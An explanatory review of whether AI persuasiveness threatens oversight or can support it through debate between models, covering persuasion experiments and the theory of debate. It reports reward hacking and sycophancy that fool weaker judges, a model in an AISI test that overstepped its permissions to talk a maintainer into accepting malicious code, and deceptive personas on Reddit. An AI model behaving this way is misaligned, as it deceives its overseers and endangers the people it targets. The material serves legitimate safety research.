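# Whether AI persuasiveness in debate is a safety risk or a tool for scalable oversight

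## What the dispute over persuasive AI is about

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that, in written conversation, AI now shifts people's views on policy more than champion human debaters can. Some AI safety researchers see this skill as a hazard to the public and to the people whose job is to check what AI systems do. Others want to use it for that checking, by having two models argue against each other in front of someone who knows less than either of them.

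### One hard question, handled two ways

Someone who knows only basic mathematics cannot tell whether a proof is correct by reading it if it is thousands of pages long and in a field they have never studied. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses this case to examine its own proposal, in which two models argue. The case also shows what can go wrong when only one model argues.

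Suppose a single model is told to argue that the proof is correct. It can explain the main steps and anything that looks odd, and answer questions, and the listener may well be convinced. But the same model, told to argue that the proof is wrong, could build a case around an odd-looking lemma. The listener has no independent way to tell which argument is right. In this arrangement, which researchers call *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer and a *judge* decides whether to accept it. The judge can be a person or another model, and is usually less knowledgeable or less capable than the AI.

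Debate adds an opponent, and Irving and colleagues call the two models Alice and Bob. Alice claims that the first mistake in the proof is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge understands none of this, so the models keep narrowing the disagreement until it comes down to a single inference. With most of the jargon removed, the paper's example is: X is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor; forgetful functors are unique; left adjoints are unique; therefore X is unique. A judge who doesn't know what an adjoint or a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. If Alice accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, she loses. She also can't switch to a different objection, because she began by saying where the *first* mistake was.

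In this procedure, called *debate*, AI debaters argue opposing sides and a judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy because people may be bad at checking logic when they don't understand the words in it. One debater might also slip in a flawed statement that looks valid, and the other might miss it.

In both procedures, experimenters usually assign the answers that models defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) give each debater one of two answers. In consultancy, they have the lone model argue for the right answer in half the runs and the wrong answer in the other half, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time. The 2018 proposal instead lets debaters pick their own answers and even agree, so nobody has to defend a falsehood.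 Assigning sides makes for a cleaner test, since an honest debater who beats every liar shows that lying does not help a debater win. It also means that, by design, models in such experiments argue for wrong answers half the time.

At Samuel Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), an audience member asked why researchers don't simply ask a model which answer it believes and have a second model review the case, as scientists review each other's papers. Bowman, who works on debate at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, replied that peer review works because people who offer to argue for a claim generally believe it. He did not want to assume the same of language models. He thought a closer comparison was a criminal trial, "where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect".

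Consultants and debaters both succeed through *persuasiveness*, which is how far a speaker moves a listener's verdict or attitude, whether or not the speaker is right. Khan and colleagues measure it by having two models debate a set of questions, swapping their sides, and counting the share of verdicts each one wins. The model with more than half is the more persuasive. This measure works even when nobody knows the correct answers, but a model can raise its score by lying better as well as by explaining better. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which uses open argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They concede that in many cases there may be no bright line between the two. An advocate who states only true facts but leaves out the unhelpful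 ones is hard to classify.

### Why approval stops being a good guide

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute to training. In some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can show the machine what to do. In others, a person can't do the task but can recognise success. Hardly anyone could steer an unfamiliar robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. In a third kind of task, people can do neither. Bowman's example is asking a model which molecules are worth testing against a new disease. A model might pull together enough information to do this better than any human expert, but its answer is of little use if nobody has reason to trust it.

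*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds the condition that the overseer should need far fewer resources than the system it supervises. Debate is one such method. Another is amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, which the model then answers.

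Such methods are needed because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, developers typically fit a second model to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with a language model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for example, a judge model votes eight times on each solution to a mathematics problem, and the reward is the share of favourable votes. A solution with six favourable votes receives 0.75, whether it is correct or the judge has made the same mistake six times.

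As long as the judge can tell good work from bad, training a model to win the judge's approval also improves its work. Once the model knows more than the judge, a wrong answer that the judge cannot fault gets the same reward as a right one, and over many thousands of training attempts the model will tend to find whatever kinds of wrong answer the judge accepts. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Kenton and colleagues list bragging, misleading the user, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among its familiar results. The problem may become routine, because developers could naturally use each generation of models to judge the next, and the judge would then nearly always be the weaker model.

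Training can make a model persuasive even if no one intends it to. Jones and Bergen note that raters who mean to reward helpfulness may instead reward answers that seem helpful. When a claim is very hard to verify, such as "minimum wages increase inflation", raters may reward an argument that is merely plausible. Consultancy matters as a comparison for this reason. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes it as the stand-in for RLHF, with one model arguing one case to a judge whose approval decides the outcome.

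### Where the proposal and the worry came from

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published the debate proposal in May 2018, while working at OpenAI. They suggested training the debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero had done. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. An analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, gave them hope that a weak judge could supervise much stronger debaters. For real judges and real questions, that hope depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they left to be tested by experiment. The public announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. It also acknowledged that people might be poor judges, either because even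 the simplest form of the dispute is beyond them or because they believe what they want to believe.

The original debate paper, "AI Safety via Debate", raises the worry about persuasion under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Irving and colleagues had no comfortable answer to it. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but nobody has defined honesty precisely enough to base rewards on it, so the debaters could collude on false statements that sound consistent. They kept the contest adversarial and observed that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a system to fool whatever rewards it, even without debate.

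Beth Barnes gave a much fuller statement of the worry in the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. Barnes had been one of the main contributors to OpenAI's 2019 research on debate, which *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes as a search for ways that non-experts can get correct answers out of experts. Barnes had also explained debate on the podcast AXRP (2021) in April, earlier in the same year as the essay.

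Barnes mainly argues that training a model to persuade is cheaper than training it to explain correctly. A developer can teach persuasion by paying people to chat with the model and then asking them what they think, but needs experts to check whether explanations are correct. Barnes estimated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations. One reader of the essay replied that the gap is widest in philosophy, where anyone can report whether an argument persuaded them but people have little idea of what would make it correct.

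Barnes's essay describes an AI so charismatic that a person who talks to it, knowing it may be lying, has an even chance of ending up trusting it above all other sources for the next few days. Barnes put a 15% probability on AI becoming this persuasive before it is capable of long-range strategic planning, and early enough for persuasion to matter in its own right, but called the essay's estimates "very made-up". Barnes also saw reasons for doubt, since evolution should have left people hard for strangers to manipulate and political canvassing seems to change few minds. Overall, the essay rates persuasion on its own as perhaps a tenth as large a threat as the more standard scenarios in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend.

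Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the idea to a much larger audience on 25 October 2023, when he predicted on X that "superhuman persuasion" would arrive well before AI surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might have "some very strange outcomes". The post had 3.7 million views in the copy on the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, Altman said that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it might gradually convince people of something that nobody intended. Cowen was less worried, and said that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade.

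### The positions

Those who see persuasiveness mainly as a risk argue that a model that can win any argument can win even when it is wrong. It could persuade its own supervisors, including the raters who grade its answers and the staff who decide whether to release it. Jones and Bergen add that persuasion helps with almost any goal, because a model that cannot do something itself may be able to talk a person into doing it. On this view, debate seems a strange remedy because it trains models in an ability that supervisors have reason to fear. Outside the laboratory, a model often has no opponent, which raises a further concern about epistemic autonomy, people's ability to form and revise beliefs by assessing reasons and sources themselves.

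Supporters of debate can accept nearly all of this about a single persuader, but they propose adding an equally skilled opponent. A judge who would never find the bad lemma among thousands of pages may still recognise the error once someone points it out, and an opponent with the same knowledge and a reward for winning has a strong incentive to do so. Kenton and colleagues think debate has a better chance than rival remedies of keeping up with stronger models because the judge's help comes from the same model that needs oversight, so it improves as that model does. This argument assumes that skill helps the debater with the true answer more than the debater with the false one. If it helps both equally, better debaters bring the judge no closer to the truth, and if it helps the debater with the false answer more, they lead the judge further from it.

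A third view is that the answer depends on who is listening, whether anyone argues back, and what the judge can check. Bowman is hopeful about debate but allows that some correct answers may have no argument simple enough for a human to follow, and that judges may have blind spots that practice cannot remove. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees, but only for debates under particular rules and for a limited class of problems. Jones and Bergen leave several outcomes open for society at large. Persuasive AI on every side could make people change their minds more often and for worse reasons, make them suspicious of argument in general, or let the better arguments win.

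Holland and colleagues go further and question whether a correct verdict is enough. A debater on the right side of a question often has several honest ways to win, and it can choose the facts, framing and order that also leave the judge with an impression about something outside the debate. In a dispute over whether a drug is safe, for instance, a debater might win with true facts that also flatter the manufacturer. The judge would get the question right but also form a view of the company that nobody had argued for or challenged.

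## How AI persuades when no one argues back

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from conversations with one persuader and no opponent. Experimenters instruct a model to change someone's mind, and the two exchange messages for about ten minutes. This setup resembles consultancy, but most of the experiments concern political opinions, which have no answer key. The experiments measure how far people's views shift, and only a few can show whether they shift towards the truth.

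### A contest with expert humans

The best evidence that AI can beat skilled human persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models. The paper, released in June 2026 and revised in November, covers four experiments and 18,978 conversations. The researchers publicly registered their plans before collecting the data.

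In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100, held a text conversation, and then rated the stance again. Software randomly paired each participant with a human persuader, a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, or a control chatbot that kept to a neutral, non-political subject. A persuader's effect is how many points higher its listeners rated the stance afterward than the control group did. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Half the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes.

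The researchers looked hard for good human persuaders. They began with 132 ordinary crowd workers from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. They then found the most persuasive crowd workers through a separate four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants, inviting roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose which stances everyone would argue for and did about eight hours of paid research. They could win a £1,000 prize, and they earned a bonus for each conversation that was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

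| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on listeners (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These figures pool the three experiments. Within the debaters' own experiment, AI led them by 6.0 points.

The researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader, since averages could hide a few exceptional individuals. The best of them, a debater who had received coaching, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average. AI led on all ten issues. Among listeners who had initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

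In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap in two ways. They first coached 43 of the debaters, over two four-hour sessions, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

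In the first experiment, debaters averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers then made some of the AI persuaders write about as little as a debater and wait about as long before replying. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Conversations with the restricted AI had as many turns as before, so the unrestricted AI's lead had not come just from keeping people talking. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the result can't show which mattered more. It does suggest that the AI's arguments, message for message, were no better than those of a well-prepared debater.

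### Counting the claims

The researchers believe the AI won through *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. An automated system picked out each factual claim in the transcripts and checked it with a web search. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12.

If the AI persuaded people with facts, the limits should have hurt its ratings as a source of information more than its ratings as company. Participants' ratings after each conversation fit this prediction. Scores for the strength of the AI's arguments and for how much people felt they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by a little over half as much, and people found the restricted AI more human.

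The number of claims also predicted which groups of persuaders did best, accounting for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 combinations of experiment and persuader type. The fit was just as good among the human groups alone. The fitted curve is logarithmic, so an increase from five claims to ten went with about the same gain in persuasion as an increase from twenty to forty. After controlling for the number of claims in each conversation, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

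The R² of 0.89 is less conclusive than it sounds because it is calculated from 13 group averages, which leaves out the scatter among the people within each group. The researchers also never varied the number of claims on its own. One of their results fits the account rather poorly. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made fewer than five, going by the reported increase, yet the two were equally persuasive.

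The researchers also don't know why making more claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. Or people might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. This last tendency would be the most troubling in a judge, because a model could exploit it by padding its arguments. That is one reason to limit the length of arguments when training debaters.

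Listeners also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were true. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, with an R² of 0.75. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether listeners felt the partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). False claims were linked as closely as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. This matters for people's epistemic autonomy, and the researchers conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on whoever builds and deploys the AI.

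### What makes a model more persuasive

The AI persuaders in the 2026 opinion experiments followed an instruction to supply information, which came from earlier research. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with tens of thousands of British adults. They randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological persuasion techniques, such as framing an issue around the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

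Personalisation also mattered little, although many people have feared that AI would tailor its case to each voter. Giving the models information about people's backgrounds and opinions added less than half a point on average. Conversation mattered more. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 52% further with GPT-4.5.

Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Changes in later training could have a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues take to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points. They also tried training for persuasion directly, with a method that resembles RLHF. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, they fitted a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the persuader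 drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of a version of GPT-4o. Anyone with modest resources could do the same, so safeguards on the largest commercial models would not be enough to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Choosing replies for their predicted effect lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate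 claims was about 13 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those settings, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Most of the evidence suggests that making false claims does not make a model more persuasive. When researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims than the same model with the ordinary information instruction, but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that inaccuracies may arise because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material.

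The trade-off also has exceptions. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations made them about five points more accurate without making them more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. So a developer may be able to build a model that is both persuasive and accurate. But training for persuasion alone doesn't reward accuracy, since listeners don't penalise errors.

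Facts played a similar part in a study of real elections. Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature). *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that the conversations changed people's preferences among candidates more than traditional video advertisements do, and that the AI persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence. The AI was less persuasive when the experimenters told it to avoid factual claims.

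### Right answers and wrong ones

Unlike political opinions, a quiz can show whether a persuader leads people towards the truth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used one in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Other researchers often cite this paper under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, who was previously its first author.

In the main experiment, 888 quiz-takers each answered ten two-choice questions, a mixture of trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, which was either another participant, who earned money for persuading them, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz-takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be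 helpful".

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose by 12.2 points to 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell by 15.1 points to 55.1%. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for the right answer and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for the wrong one. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, accuracy rose by 8.3 points when the model argued for the right answer and fell by 17.5 points when it argued for the wrong one.

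This setup is effectively consultancy, and the lone persuader gave its judges little help. Claude's two results average just under 69%, slightly below what people scored without help. The human persuaders' results average almost exactly 70%. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, but its extra skill helped people about as much as it misled them.

Claude's persuasiveness began about 13 points above the human level but fell by about a point with each question, mostly because quiz-takers grew less willing to follow it when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. People went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% of the time afterwards. They showed no similar loss of trust in human persuaders.

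This analysis was exploratory, but it makes sense because a person who catches an adviser in one error has a reason to discount the rest of its advice. This defence works only if the listener already knows some of the answers. A person supervising an AI on a proof or a drug design that is beyond them may never catch an error.

Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that AI persuades partly by sounding certain. They found that Claude used more words expressing total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and that this could account for some of its advantage over humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this explanation and found no support for it. The AI in that study used fewer such words than the humans, and controlling for them did not reduce its lead. The two studies used different models and tasks, so expressing certainty may still help in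 a quick exchange about a trivia question. For longer arguments about policy, the number of claims is a better-supported explanation.

### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's answer on a survey is easier than getting them to do something. In the fourth experiment of the contest with debaters and canvassers, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave larger amounts.

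Here the researchers gave the AI different instructions, telling it to explain concretely what each donation achieves, because earlier research had found that fact-heavy conversations are better at changing opinions than at producing political action. What helps an AI win arguments may therefore differ from what helps it get people to act.

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's research, which involved more than 80,000 participants across dozens of studies. In one study of 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition from around 21% to around 40%, according to the summary of the review in Faisal's *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (2026).

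Signing a petition and giving away part of a small windfall are both small requests. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the donation result is overstated, because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound and larger decisions may work differently. The task was also unusual for professional fundraisers, who normally ask strangers for their own money. The donation result is good evidence that AI can affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that charities should replace their canvassers with it.

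### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers invited their participants back. Among the 2,782 people who returned from the three opinion experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

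The 2025 study found that much more of the effect remained after a month, between 36% and 42% for conversations with GPT-4o. It used different models and issues, so the two results can't be combined to show how quickly the effect fades, but both show that most of it does. The part that lasted helps answer the suspicion that participants in these experiments tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, since that would hardly explain a difference that was still there months later.

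A two-point shift could matter in a close election if enough people had the conversation. It could also matter if people often had such conversations with a chatbot they used every day, because each one might renew the effect or add to it. The researchers list this among the questions for future work.

### Whether it happens outside experiments

All these participants had agreed to take part and were paid for it. They gave a persuader ten minutes or more of their attention, which campaigners can seldom count on. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention, and that persuading them is the easy part once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI would persuade a voter for between $48 and $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods.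 That saving would be useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending but lost heavily. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing caused by AI advertising should have favoured the Republicans. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns reach real audiences, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli calls the persuasion seen in experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the volunteers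 may not hold their views strongly and tend to treat the AI as a trusted source.

The evidence from advertising is weaker than it looks because AI-generated advertisements don't involve conversation, which the experiments found gives AI much of its advantage. Polls also miss for many reasons. Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. One campaign that used AI to hold text conversations with voters reported that only 1.7% of them replied and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two to three voters in every thousand. An hour is a demanding threshold, since the experiments got their results in 15 minutes, but even if everyone who replied had talked for long enough, the campaign would have reached fewer than one voter in fifty.

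One reply is that experiments may understate what AI can do, because ethics rules prevent researchers from letting it deceive people. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on material from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly had the model post on the forum itself, it did better than 98% of users at changing minds. It posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Developers who test their models for manipulation under more controlled conditions could miss this. However, the two tests measured different things, and the forum favours persuaders because its members come there to have their minds changed.

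Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and in the October 2026 essay places AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and leading movements. In a December essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) makes a similar estimate for real-world settings and notes that sales, marketing and similar industries have adopted AI more slowly than one would expect if it were already as good as their professionals. Linch's worry is about future AI, so a midterm election with no visible effects from AI persuasion is weak evidence against it. Linch argues that AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future, and that this skill would help with many of the likeliest ways for AI to take power from people.

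Another reply, from the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?*, accepts that single messages are not especially powerful but suggests that the main risk may be the scale, speed and coordination with which people can deploy AI-generated content. An operation whose messages each persuade almost nobody might still matter if it sends enough of them, although the failed operations in OpenAI's report suggest that volume alone does not attract an audience.

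Persuasion can also do harm without swaying a whole electorate. AISI points to reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. In one of AISI's own tests in 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Such an attempt needs to persuade only one person, and opinion polls would never detect it.

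The best argument from Simon and Tadepalli is that most people won't sit through a long, fact-filled conversation with a machine unless someone pays them. But developers do pay people to supervise AI by rating its answers. Unlike a voter, who can close the window, a rater has to finish reading and give a verdict. The artificial conditions of the experiments, with a captive listener, a long stream of claims and no opponent, are therefore close to a rater's normal working conditions.

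## Why an opponent might make persuasion favour the truth

A rater who hears only one side of a question can check it only against their own knowledge, and a more skilful persuader can overcome that knowledge whether the answer it defends is right or wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how far the rater's accuracy can fall and what an opponent could change.

### One speaker, then two

Suppose a consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge can be correct either by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one, so:

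accuracy = ½ × p(convinces when right) + ½ × (1 − p(convinces when wrong))

By this formula, the people Claude tried to persuade in Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment were just under 69% accurate. A much better persuader might succeed 99% of the time when right and 97% of the time when wrong, which would leave the judge 51% accurate. One who always succeeded would leave the judge 50% accurate, no better than chance. The formula simplifies to ½ plus half the difference between the two success rates, and that difference shrinks to zero as both rates approach 100%.

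In a debate, two speakers compete for one verdict, and the Elo system used to rate chess players describes that situation well. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into a probability that the stronger one wins. Give a debater one rating for when it defends correct answers and another for when it defends wrong ones. The gap between them is its *truth advantage*, meaning how much more persuasive it is when assigned the correct answer. If two copies of the same debater take opposite sides, then:

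accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 0 points gives a judge accuracy of 50%, a gap of 100 gives 64%, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. The formula depends only on the gap, so if training adds 300 points to both ratings, the judge's accuracy does not change.

The table compares the two procedures for a hypothetical model whose truth advantage stays at 100 points while its general skill rises. For consultancy, it treats the judge's resistance as an opponent with a fixed rating.

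| Model's skill above the judge's resistance (Elo points) | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 64% |
| 400 | 52% | 64% |
| 800 | 50% | 64% |

An opponent therefore stops extra skill from doing harm, but the skill helps only if the gap grows. If the gap falls to −100 points, the judge is right only 36% of the time. The average gap can also mislead. A debater with a gap of 400 points on half the questions and −200 on the rest averages 100, yet its judges would be right about 57% of the time overall and wrong three times out of four on the questions where the gap is −200.

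Whether real debaters have a truth advantage is an empirical question. For instance, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate made human judges more accurate and consultancy did not. There are also theoretical reasons to expect a truth advantage.

### How the game narrows a dispute

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge picks the winner, perhaps with the instruction to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". Because the game is zero-sum, a debater that spots a false statement by its opponent has an incentive to expose it.

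"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early could have chosen either destination, so the debate has to continue until one side no longer believes it can change the judge's mind.

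A debate covers only a small part of the full case for an answer. The full case is like a tree in which every claim branches into the points for and against it, and the judge follows a single path from the trunk to a twig. That path is informative only because each debater chose, at every fork, the branch it thought would damage its opponent most, and the judge would learn much less from it if the debaters were weak. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess a single move in a game of Go can still watch two professionals play, count the score at the end, and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

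As in the dispute over the lemma, Alice cannot change her story. If she answers Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues tested how much this matters with a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two other programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could misreport a pixel. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to name a false digit at the start, but 74.4% when its opponent could wait to see which mistake the judge was likely to make.

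Irving and colleagues played a similar game informally with people, using ordinary language. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge did not. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If Alice says that one spot is the cat's green eye, Bob, who has to claim the animal is a dog, might say it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green above or below that spot. Bob now has to invent a second detail that fits the first, and sooner or later they disagree about a pixel that Alice can reveal. The researchers found it extremely hard to lie in this game once the players knew how to play. The honest player has the advantage because they can stay consistent by consulting the picture, without having to invent details.

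### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues made their analogy with complexity theory precise by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows at a manageable rate as questions get longer.

The questions such a judge can answer on its own form a class called P. If one powerful model may show the judge a solution, the judge can also handle problems in NP, whose solutions can be hard to find but are easy to check, as with a large sudoku. Letting an opponent reply extends the range again, because Alice now wins only if she has a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another layer of this kind. If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if it needed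 an astronomically long time. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can reduce a large amount of work to one small check. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. Her two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again picks a wrong one. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether that number is prime. Counting the primes below a trillion would take only about twenty more rounds.

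The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who always gets the last check right. Irving and colleagues do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

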